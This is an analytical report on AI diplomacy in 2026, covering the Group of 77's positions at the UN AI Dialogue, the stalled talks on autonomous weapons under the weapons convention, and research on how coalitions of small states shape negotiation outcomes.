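| China, the group's largest economy | Open-source technology; practical recommendations from the panel | No mention of open source; the panel supplies evidence |
| India, its most populous member | Equal attention to AI's benefits; no policy prescriptions from the panel | Benefits come first; states give the political direction |
| United Arab Emirates, a rich oil exporter | Safer AI; rights of women, children and disabled people; sustainable data centres | A paragraph on safety and responsibility; these groups absent |
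| Bangladesh, a large garment exporter | Protection from job losses and from dependence on large technology companies | Neither |
| Nepal, a small landlocked country | A real say for the least developed and landlocked countries; standards for energy use | "No country behind", without naming either group |
| Uganda, one of the poorest members | Means to evaluate advanced AI systems; a share of the profits from data | Stronger regulators and research centres; wider participation in the data economy |

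All six wanted developing countries to gain more from AI, and the joint statement reflects that accurately. It leaves out most points that only one country raised, and it plays down concern about safety. Kenya wanted independent oversight and systems that auditors can examine. Algeria passed on experts' warnings about AI becoming too powerful and too autonomous, and complained that companies are often driven by competition, power and profit. India, by contrast, warned the panel not to focus only on risk.

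The members disagreed about the panel's job. Speaking for the group in June, Uruguay asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India aligned itself with that statement, then told the panel to avoid prescribing policy. By July the group's text described the panel as a source of evidence, as India preferred. But Bengio had told the June meeting that the panel did not make recommendations, which is enough to explain the change.

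These comparisons overstate how independently the members agree with their group. Uganda's delegate called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries, in almost the same words as the group's earlier statements. A small foreign ministry may adopt the group's language because it agrees, or because the text is ready to use. Points that appear only in a national statement, such as Uganda's request for a share of data profits, are better evidence of what that government wants.

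### Whose interests set the text

The best argument that the group speaks for its poorest members is that most of them would otherwise go unheard. Eighteen members besides Uruguay spoke for themselves in June, and only four of them (Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Nepal and Uganda) were among the forty or so countries that the UN classes as least developed. Group speakers also got five minutes instead of three and could speak early.

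The group's procedural requests support the same conclusion. It asked the organisers not to hold sessions at the same time, because many of its delegations are small, and it pressed for travel support and interpretation. In 2025 it opposed moving an annual Dialogue from city to city, since that would make it harder for developing countries to take part. China and India can send enough diplomats to cover parallel sessions anywhere, so these requests mainly served other members, though the large members gave up nothing by making them.

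Critics can answer that the July statement avoids the questions on which rich and poor members would have to bargain with each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donors gave $100 million for AI training and equipment. If all 134 members shared it equally, each would get about $750,000. If only the forty poorest shared it, each would get $2.5 million. Giving priority to the least developed members would therefore go against the immediate interest of most of the group, and the July statement contains no request for it.

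It also does not name those countries, though the group's statements of January 2025, September 2025 and January 2026 all did. The members had approved that wording before, so the need for unanimity cannot by itself explain its omission. The drafters may have thought "developing countries" covered everyone.

The group's failure to mention dependence on foreign suppliers is harder to excuse. South Centre told the same Dialogue that developing countries risk becoming more dependent on external AI, including systems trained on their own national data. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) quotes two civil society networks that blamed "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations". In its statement, the group said only that AI capabilities and computing remain "highly concentrated". A member that sells AI to the others has reason to prefer wording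 that doesn't name the suppliers.

But China does not seem to have controlled the text. It omits China's call for open-source technology and April's point about unilateral sanctions, which would have suited a country subject to American limits on chips. Kenya led the negotiations in 2025. The group more likely looked for wording that no member would mind than followed its largest member. However, it does not publish its internal drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the wording instead reflects a private objection by China or India.

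A text that offends nobody hurts the group's poorest members. The rest of the group can agree to ask outsiders for help, but the poorest also need terms from suppliers and money from richer developing countries, some of which belong to the group.

### What the group obtained

The group's largest gain is a forum that every UN member can attend. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" and that governments could not build the UN again today (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The resolution also guarantees a developing country one of the Dialogue's two chairs. El Salvador, a member of the group, filled that seat in 2026 and co-chaired with Estonia. The two ambassadors chose the main topics and wrote the summary.

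That summary contains the best evidence of the group's influence on the Dialogue itself. Uruguay's delegates had argued that the next divide would concern the capacity to develop, govern and adapt AI more than access to it. The co-chairs' summary, as CADE describes it, stresses moving beyond access towards the capacity to "develop, shape and govern AI". Other speakers made similar points, and one of the co-chairs came from the group, so the resemblance does not prove that the speech changed anyone's mind. But governments preparing the next Dialogue will start from a text that contains the group's main argument.

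Participation was wide, though the figures differ. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) reports that the summary gives more than 3,000 participants, while the co-chairs had said 2,200 just after the event. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa. It also notes that the United States took little or no part in the Dialogue, which leaves the Group of 77 making requests in the absence of the government with the most influence over AI companies.

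Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, object to the request's assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, because it draws attention away from who profits and whether the technology works in development projects. A health ministry could spend scarce money on an unreliable diagnostic system and still count as having closed the divide. The Group of 77's emphasis on regulators and research centres partly addresses this problem, since a country with its own experts can reject a bad system, but the Group's statement provides no way to decide when a country should do so.

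Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that smaller coalitions, such as groups of countries that share computing power, are more promising. Costa Rica, also a member of the Group of 77, proposed in Geneva that willing countries agree by 2027 on common terms, risk classes and incident reports. This proposal is much more specific than anything in the joint statement, probably because Costa Rica did not first have to get it approved by the group's 130-plus governments.

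The group did not secure guaranteed funding. The summary notes calls for more investment in computing power and skills, but these are not binding. Under the resolution, the UN staff who support the panel and the Dialogue must work within existing resources, and travel support depends on donations. In April, eight months after the Assembly adopted those terms, the group was still asking what anyone had done about travel. Bengio told the Assembly that meeting in person in Madrid had been vital to the panel's first report, and appealed to governments to keep paying for such meetings.

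This result is partly due to the group's own choices. In its published statements during the 2025 negotiations, it asked for openness about funding rather than a guaranteed budget, and in July it asked for voluntary finance. Demanding compulsory contributions might have driven donors away, and would have raised the question of what China and the Gulf states should pay. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. The Assembly can revisit the terms when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens that September, and may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

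## Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. In November 2026 nearly 100 countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules there, but the conference agreed to much less.

### The weapons and the convention

An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, using its sensors and a stored description of what to look for. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot decides when to fire is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

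On 4 September 2026 an expert group of the convention's parties agreed on a fuller description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that what mattered was what a system could do, regardless of what its makers had designed it for. The description covers a system that selects its own targets from a class, such as tanks, but apparently not one sent against a particular formation that its operators have chosen.

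The convention has five protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines or blinding lasers. The newest dates from 2003, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), argues that consensus under the convention "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his reports are the most detailed public record of the conference.

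### How the coalition grew

In September 2025 Brazil's delegation told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the group's draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 42 included France and Germany but not Britain, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined that November, bringing the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). Another 26 countries joined in March 2026 and four more in September, making 76. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, more than the 65 needed for a majority.

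The later figures come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. But it names the countries, so anyone can check the list. Some of the states that joined in March probably did so through a single statement by the African Group, which is little evidence of how hard each government would fight for a treaty.

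The 76 also supported a stronger text than the one that reached the November conference. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that in the expert group's last week, Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable and traceable.

Press reports used several much larger numbers for the coalition, and they measure different things.

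| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | A UN resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding |
| 130 | A binding instrument in general, at any time since monitoring began |
| Nearly 100 | Negotiations on a binding ban, around the time of the November conference |
| 76 | Negotiations based on the expert group's text; some of these states had not endorsed binding rules |
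| 7 | A formal proposal to draft a protocol in 2027 |

The 163 votes in favour came on 29 October in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. The full Assembly votes later on what the committee adopts, and the count can change. In 2024 it rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the full Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. At least 35 of the 163 states in favour were not parties to the convention and had no part in its decisions.

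Support in the committee had barely grown, with 161 states in favour in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026, but the wording had become more demanding. The 2025 resolution only asked the parties to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation", which Stop Killer Robots complained about in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

### The conference of November 2026

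Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee, then suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028. The United States wanted five years to develop a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

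The conference opened on 16 November without an agenda, because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Russian diplomats had complained that the EU used its speaking time for politics, meaning its condemnations of the war in Ukraine. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons there.

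When the talks began, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan was weakened. By Thursday evening delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, though nobody seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

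The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group will develop it and can recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted a missed opportunity.

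Because the decisive meetings were closed, reports differ on who resisted. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" but did not name them. Løvold blames Russia and the United States, and Africanews adds Israel. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, cites diplomats who thought Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a compromise. The article lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law, but also describes European states as open to a new protocol.

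Delegates' statements in September are a better guide, though their governments may have changed position by November. The table draws on an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey's entry comes from the expert group's last day.

| Country | What its delegates wanted next |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Negotiations on a binding protocol |
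| South Africa | "A clear negotiating mandate", within the convention |
| France | Possibly negotiations, but in any case a mandate everyone could accept |
| Britain | A mandate with "broad support"; no call for negotiations |
| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate"; no call for treaty negotiations |
| United States | Several years of further work, including on how existing law applies |
| India | More time to "continue deliberations" |
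| Turkey | No step towards a binding instrument |
| Russia | A group that would "remain a forum for discussions" |

France therefore looks misplaced on a list of countries that resisted negotiations, and Turkey belongs on it. Russia was probably the last to hold out, but the record cannot show how many others were relieved that it did, because a government that shares an objection can keep quiet and let another take the blame.

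### The military powers' case

Russia's delegates said they saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because the law of war already applies to these weapons. That law requires armies to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. The delegates also said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. This is possible, since a machine that recognises tanks more reliably than a frightened soldier might kill fewer bystanders. But if the argument for these weapons depends on their reliability, it is odd that the states resisting new rules also pressed for changes to a text that lost its references to reliability.

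The existing law also assumes that someone can judge an attack beforehand. A commander who doesn't know where or when a weapon will strike can hardly estimate how many civilians will be nearby. The Red Cross therefore wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

American delegates argued that the experts needed more time, for example to settle when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it. The argument had some substance, since France, which was open to negotiations, also listed legal reviews of modified systems among the unfinished questions. But negotiators could have settled such questions while drafting a treaty, as Mexico's delegates wanted.

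India's delegates said that rules should not impede legitimate research and that countries "inhabit different security realities". Pakistan, whose regional security situation is much the same, wanted the conference to be bolder. It may simply expect to gain more from limits on India's weapons than it would lose from limits on its own.

Singapore's delegates made the most persuasive point. They hoped for binding rules eventually, but said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and use these weapons stayed out.

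### Why a majority was not enough

Under consensus, a text can go no further than the most reluctant party will accept. Fifty more supporters would not have changed what Russia would accept, unless their number made refusal more embarrassing. That may have happened to a small extent. Russia wanted only discussions in September but agreed in November to the drafting of an instrument, though it kept its power to block the result.

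Supporters of a treaty also had a veto. Brazil's delegates had said in September that merely continuing to deliberate was unacceptable, and Austria's had said it would solve nothing, so either country could have rejected the final wording. But a collapse of the talks would have suited a government that wanted no new rules, so the veto was much less useful to the treaty's supporters than to Russia.

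Human Rights Watch (2022) identified four obstacles in the convention: the parties lack a common purpose, they need consensus, they set no deadlines, and some of them threaten the participation of others. The new mandate sets a deadline but leaves the other three obstacles in place. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because the closed talks had excluded several states that were not parties.

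Article 8 of the convention offered another route. A state can propose a new protocol, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN must call a conference open to every country. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route if consensus failed. On paper the coalition had five more parties than it needed, but its members accepted the weaker mandate. Some supporters clearly wanted to keep the military powers in the talks. South Africa's delegates, for instance, warned against moving the subject to a forum outside the convention.

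Governments have bypassed the consensus rule before, banning anti-personnel landmines in a 1997 treaty and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, in a 2008 treaty. No single state could veto either treaty, and the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. ICRC (2026), a Red Cross paper, cites both as proof that treaties can successfully ban or restrict unacceptable weapons. The treaties bind their members, but members can leave. ThePrint reported that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weakness, since the countries most likely to need such weapons against a non-member would be the most tempted to leave.

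The consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers prohibited them before their use became widespread, and the Red Cross, in its paper, calls on governments to repeat that success. The precedent is weaker for autonomous weapons because armies have already begun to use them, including in Ukraine, and have invested money in them and made plans that rely on them.

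The summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, avoid the veto by asking governments only for a voluntary endorsement. Even so, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not endorse the closing text of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 governments attending, 35 did. Three months earlier, the Netherlands and South Korea had won 163 votes for a resolution on military AI in the UN's First Committee, and the United States was one of five countries that voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Governments may be more willing to vote for a resolution about the world's armies than to endorse principles for their own.

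### Groups and their members

The seven countries that proposed a protocol did so in their own names. Brazil also spoke for others, and its mandate was unusually clear because each country behind its joint statement, 47 by September 2026, had agreed to the text. That agreement did not authorise Brazil to give up the text in negotiations, so the concessions made on the last night depended on each government's own decision not to object.

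The African Group told the experts in March that it supported a binding instrument, and in September that the experts' text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The individual African governments whose statements are available agree with the group. South Africa asked for negotiations, Nigeria's defence minister called for rules that preserve human control, and Egypt wanted a fixed deadline. No African country voted against the October resolution. The group's members differ over what to do if the convention fails. South Africa wants to stay with it, and others have not committed themselves.

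The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, is a weaker case. It called in 2017 for an instrument with prohibitions and regulations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots*. Its members include Belarus and North Korea, two of the five countries that opposed the October resolution, and Iran and Saudi Arabia, which abstained. A nine-year-old common position is poor evidence of what the members want now.

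India, one of the Movement's founders, shows how much a member's position can differ from its group's. It voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In November 2025 it voted for a resolution on the subject, and India (2025) thanked the sponsors for their efforts to accommodate its concerns. That resolution required very little, so the vote is weak evidence that India had changed its position. Ten months later, in the forum where India has a veto, its delegates asked for more deliberation and warned against "stigmatization" of new technologies.

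The statements in Geneva are better evidence of India's position than its vote in New York, because a General Assembly resolution binds nobody. India's other votes are consistent with that position. It supported the 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs, which India (2025) explained was because it does not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict. The experts' final text also covers only the law of war, which suits India, although Human Rights Watch names only Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

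India speaks for developing countries at AI summits, but on autonomous weapons most of them want negotiations, while India has asked for delay. India may have sound military reasons for this, but a small country without an arms industry has little cause to share them.

### China's call for a ban

China seems closer to the majority. In April 2018 its delegates said they wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2018) added China to the list of countries calling for a ban. China's call covered only use, whereas campaigners also wanted to ban development and production.

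China's definition narrows the ban much further. In a position paper that year, it gave five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of circumstances and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, and a drone that hunts for tanks by itself but obeys an order to return would fall outside the definition. China could therefore support this ban and go on developing nearly everything its armed forces might use.

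The experts' description of September 2026 is much broader, and China joined the consensus on it. This was a small concession because the description creates no obligations. China abstained in October on a resolution that called for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations speaks of China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

China's abstention is informative because a vote in favour would have carried little risk of leaving it facing a treaty. Russia and the United States were already certain to resist one in Geneva, and a vote in favour would have put China on the side of most of the developing world. China may have abstained to avoid embarrassing Russia, or to avoid committing itself in case the two objectors gave way. It was reportedly open to a protocol during the conference, but no published Chinese proposal would cover the autonomous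 weapons that armies are likely to buy.

### Campaigners who speak for civilians

Stop Killer Robots said after the conference that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Its member organisations can hold its leaders to account, but civilians and humanity at large can't. The campaign therefore does no better on the test of mandate than an AI company that claims to work for everyone.

Some evidence suggests that its aims match public opinion. In a survey published in October, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons, and results in France and Germany were similar (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, was behind the survey, and "control" is easy to support. People might answer differently if asked whether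 their own army should give up a weapon that an enemy keeps. People living under bombardment might also answer differently.

The campaigners regard a ban on autonomous weapons that target people as essential to protecting civilians. They nevertheless urged governments to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, which contains no such ban, and to add the ban later. They made this compromise without consulting the people on whose behalf they acted, but they stated it openly and gave their reasons, as Pitkin would require of a representative who uses independent judgement.

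They were less flexible about the mandate. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots advised governments to reject any mandate that would not lead to a protocol, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". If governments had followed this advice, the campaign would have lost the process it has worked on for years. A group that mainly wanted to keep its place in the talks would more likely have welcomed two more years of them. But the loss would have been limited, because many campaigners would prefer talks outside the convention, where no single state could silence them.

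The campaign has so far built a larger coalition, or at least reported one accurately. Its influence cannot be separated from that of the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and news of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The campaign has no arms contracts to win, but it depends on attention and donations, and a failed conference can attract both. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged her government to prepare a parallel process modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

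## How coalition membership changes outcomes

Nearly 100 governments wanted treaty talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 and did not get them, but their failure doesn't show whether any one of them would have done better alone. To find out, a researcher would need records of many negotiations, including what coalition members and non-members wanted beforehand. AI diplomacy has so far produced four summits, two UN bodies and a few smaller agreements, which are far too few cases. Climate and trade talks have gone on for decades, so most of the evidence about coalitions comes from them.

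### What a coalition adds

A country with two delegates cannot attend six meetings at once. Betzold and Castro (2017) describe this problem at the yearly UN climate conferences, where small delegations also have to follow technical subjects from deforestation to fuel for ships. If ten such countries agree on a common position, they can divide the meetings, and a forestry expert from one can work for all ten. In trade talks, most developing countries could not work out what a proposed commitment would cost them. *Different paths to power* (Hopewell, 2014) quotes a negotiator who warned that without technical capacity "people will take your wallet". Brazil and India did the analysis for their allies.

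Having more members helps a coalition most where decisions are made by majority vote. Under a consensus rule, every state can already object, so allies add no formal power, but they make it easier to keep objecting. Narlikar and Tussie (2003) observe in *Bargaining Together in Cancun* that countries find it easier to refuse a poor deal when others refuse it too.

A coalition may also win a place in the talks where a few governments settle the text. Every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) formally has an equal say, but a small group of governments does the main bargaining in informal "Green Room" meetings and then takes the result to everyone else. A single small island could hardly expect a seat there, though The Round Table's *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations* reports that the WTO's group of small and vulnerable economies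 often takes part.

Allies can also trade support. Suppose one island cares mostly about payments for its forests and another about rules for shipping. Each can support the other's demand in return for support on its own, and neither gives up much. Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012) note in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* that a longer agenda allows more of these trades but also gives allies more to disagree about.

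### What it costs

A coalition's common position is a compromise, so a member that wants something very different gives up a lot in exchange for the extra weight. The compromise is also hard to change once bargaining begins. Some officials told Narlikar and Tussie that developing countries had enough trouble agreeing on one joint position, let alone a fallback.

The largest member of a coalition may control the text, since it often has the most experts and writes the first draft. Small states that joined because they lacked experts are poorly equipped to check that draft.

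A leader can also make a deal for itself. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, from 1986 to 1994, Brazil and India led a group of ten countries against new rules on services, investment and intellectual property. The United States and other rich countries broke up the group with offers and threats. Once Brazil had given way, India stood alone and had to accept the rules too. About two decades later, an Indian trade official told Hopewell that Brazil had "a history of abandoning developing country positions". Narlikar and Tussie compare such collapses to dominoes. When one member leaves, the others have more reason to leave too, because they fear being the last.

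### A bargaining example

An example with invented numbers shows how these gains and costs combine. Suppose governments are negotiating the price that poor countries will pay for computing time, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten small states want 20 but have no bargaining weight separately, because nobody minds if one of them walks out. A large state that both buys and sells wants 60 and has a weight of 10. The established suppliers want 90 and have a weight of 20. If the outcome is the weighted average of these positions, it is

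(10 × 60 + 20 × 90) ÷ 30 = 80

Now suppose the small states join the large one. Acting together, they add a weight of 10, which gives the bloc 20, the same as the suppliers. If the bloc takes position *c*, the outcome is (*c* + 90) ÷ 2.

| What the small states do | Outcome | Distance from the 20 they want |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unorganised | 80 | 60 |
| Join the large state, *c* = 40 | 65 | 45 |
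| Join the large state, *c* = 60 | 75 | 55 |
| Join the large state, *c* = 75 | 82.5 | 62.5 |
| Form their own bloc with a weight of 10 | 65 | 45 |

Joining helps the small states only if *c* is below 70. They gain even when the large state ignores them and imposes its own preference of 60, because their added weight still pulls the price down. They lose at 75, which is worse than the large state's own starting position. A leader might accept 75 if the suppliers offered it something separately, such as a licence to buy their best chips.

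The last row, where the small states organise themselves, matters most for judging a leader. They get 65 without giving up any of their own position. The large state offers them something better only if it accepts a position below 40, the midpoint between what it wants and what they want. So a leader that says small states need it is right only if they cannot organise without it, perhaps because they lack staff or don't trust each other to keep to a shared position.

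The arithmetic rewards exaggeration, since a party can pull the average further by asking to pay less than it really wants to. It also applies only if the talks end in a deal, and many do not.

### Island states and other parties in climate talks

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, measured how close countries came to getting what they asked for. The data came from interviews in 2009 and 2010 with delegates from 58 countries, who placed their governments on scales for eight issues, such as emission cuts and money for adapting to a warmer climate. Weiler compared their answers with the agreements that governments reached in Cancún in December 2010:

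success = (1 − distance from position to outcome ÷ greatest possible distance) × 100

The unorganised small states in the example would score 25, because they are 60 points from the outcome and the greatest possible distance is 80.

With other factors held constant, the largest economies scored over 30 points more than the smallest, and the countries most vulnerable to climate change scored about 16 points more than the least vulnerable. Countries that produced a large share of emissions did worse. Delegation size made almost no difference once Weiler controlled for the size of the economy. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more staff means more influence, because a small delegation in a coalition can rely on its allies' experts, who aren't counted in its size.

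The clearest result was that countries with more extreme positions scored lower, by between 0.6 and 1 point for each point further they stood from the average. This is not a good reason on its own for a small state to join a coalition with a moderate position, because these scores, like those for the 1992 climate convention, tend to be low for extreme parties however much influence they exerted. The scores also rest on stated positions, which may differ from what a government privately wants. In the example, a small state that forms a bloc with the others and gets a price of 65 would score 31 if its delegate named its real wish of 20, but 62 for the same price if the delegate named a compromise of 40.

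Weiler did not test whether coalition membership itself helps. The study grouped countries by coalition only to correct the margins of error, because allies tend to behave alike.

The Alliance of Small Island States is the best-known coalition of weak countries in climate talks. Twenty-four islands founded it in 1990, and by 2012 it had 39 members, which together had less than 1% of the world's population, economic output or emissions. It won small islands a seat on the bureau that runs the climate conferences, which previously had seats only for the UN's five regional groups. It later won them seats on the boards of several climate funds. Tuvalu or Samoa probably could not have obtained such seats alone.

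Betzold and colleagues examined whether the islands stayed united as the agenda grew. They coded 176 written submissions from 1995 to 2011, along with delegate lists and reports of open meetings, and conducted some interviews. In the early 2000s, the Alliance accounted for 72% of the islands' written references to cutting emissions. From 2006 to 2011, its share fell to 19%, and 23 members submitted views of their own. Most of these repeated or sharpened the common position. For example, the Alliance wanted rich countries to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2020, and the Maldives asked for 45%.

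The Alliance's members disagreed about forests. Papua New Guinea, Guyana and others with large forests wanted to sell carbon credits for protecting them, while Tuvalu opposed bringing forests into the carbon market. The Alliance made no joint submission on the scheme. This spared its members a compromise that some would have hated, but each had to argue without the others' support.

The islands' gains also varied by issue. At the Durban conference in 2011, they obtained much of what they wanted on adaptation, finance and technology, but the agreement on emissions fell well short of their demands. Larger countries could grant the islands seats and funds fairly easily, but to cut emissions deeply they would have had to change their own economies.

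### Brazil, India and China in trade talks

In September 2003 a coalition of developing countries known as the G22 confronted the United States and the European Union at a WTO meeting in Cancún. Narlikar and Tussie interviewed delegates before, during and after the meeting to find out why the coalition held together when most observers expected it to split. Brazil exports food and wanted open markets, while India wanted to protect hundreds of millions of small farmers. The two countries joined in attacking American and European farm subsidies, and they wrote exceptions for developing countries into the joint proposal.

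Two years earlier, at Doha, another coalition led by India had demanded concessions, offered almost nothing in return and fallen apart at the end. The G22 was just as demanding. At Cancún the United States reportedly offered some Central American members better access for their goods and threatened to slow down regional trade talks, but they stayed in the coalition. Narlikar and Tussie attribute this largely to Brazil, India and China, which showed no sign of defecting, so the smaller members had less reason to fear being left on their own.

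The meeting collapsed over other subjects before the hardest bargaining on agriculture began, so the G22 never went through it, and its members left united but without a deal. Narlikar and Tussie suggest that such a coalition should first convince the other side that it will hold out and only then offer concessions. After the meeting, according to Hopewell, American pressure drove five countries out of the coalition, which later replaced them and grew.

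Hopewell spent 15 months on fieldwork between 2007 and 2010 and interviewed 157 negotiators, officials, business representatives and campaigners. Until 2003, the WTO's inner circle consisted of the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada. Brazil and India then replaced Japan and Canada, even though Japan and Canada had larger economies and traded more. Economic size therefore cannot explain the change, but Brazil and India's leadership of a coalition probably does. One negotiator said the United States and the EU "aren't talking to India because India is India", but because other countries might follow it in refusing a deal.

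The followers also gained, at least in the negotiating drafts, which came to include cuts of 80% in the EU's permitted farm support and 70% in America's, and exemptions for products that poor farmers depend on. But the talks stalled in 2008 and the WTO declared an impasse in 2011, so most of these gains never took effect. Developing countries got more from two agreements on medicines. In 2001 WTO members accepted that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health, and in 2003 they allowed exports of cheap generic drugs to countries without factories of their own. India had pushed for both, partly because its drug companies stood to gain, but patients in countries without a drugs industry could also benefit.

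As the coalition's leader, Brazil did not demand access to other developing countries' markets, which its farm exporters wanted, because the demand would have split the coalition. This was a real concession to its followers, although Brazil made it to keep allies it needed. The followers were not always satisfied. In 2008, when a deal seemed close, developing countries with quite different interests criticised what Brazil and India had accepted in the Green Room.

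Narlikar and Tussie, writing soon after Cancún, describe China as leading the G22 alongside Brazil and India. Hopewell instead describes a follower that let the other two speak for it, because its huge exports already frightened many governments. Hopewell's account draws on more interviews, including some in Beijing, and covers more years. The United States brought China into the inner circle in 2008, expecting help against India, but China sided with India on protection for farmers. China thus had enough economic weight to refuse a deal by itself, but for years it preferred not to set the agenda. It departed from that habit by founding WAICO.

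### Small states in the General Assembly

*A Concerted Effort* (Streif, 2013) describes research by Diana Panke of the University of Freiburg on how states of very different strength negotiate in the General Assembly, where each has one vote. Large groups can use their collective bargaining power, but their members usually differ more, which makes it harder to agree on a precise request. Small groups lack the votes and depend on persuasion, though they can still win over other countries if they work closely together.

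Across more than 500 international negotiations, African states could take an active part only if they had enough diplomats. The weaker and smaller states benefited most from speaking through regional groups.

Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues (2024) studied the largest group in *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue*. They interviewed diplomats and UN staff, analysed votes and followed four recent negotiations. The members still mostly vote together, but many small missions have too few diplomats to help write the positions they vote for. A few members that others call "radicals" have much more influence inside the group than in world politics generally. China, once a silent observer, has become something like a "big brother". There is thus a real danger that the largest member will control the group, but a small member with enough determined diplomats can also steer it.

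The group won one of its clearest recent successes, in a dispute over international tax, without its usual search for a common position. A number of members took their proposal to the Assembly and defeated the rich countries with the votes of the rest of the group. On AI, the group has negotiated by consensus and won wording on training but no guaranteed money.

### States choose their coalitions

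All these studies share a flaw called self-selection. States choose whether to join a coalition, so members differ from non-members before the talks begin. If members then do better, the cause may be whatever led them to join.

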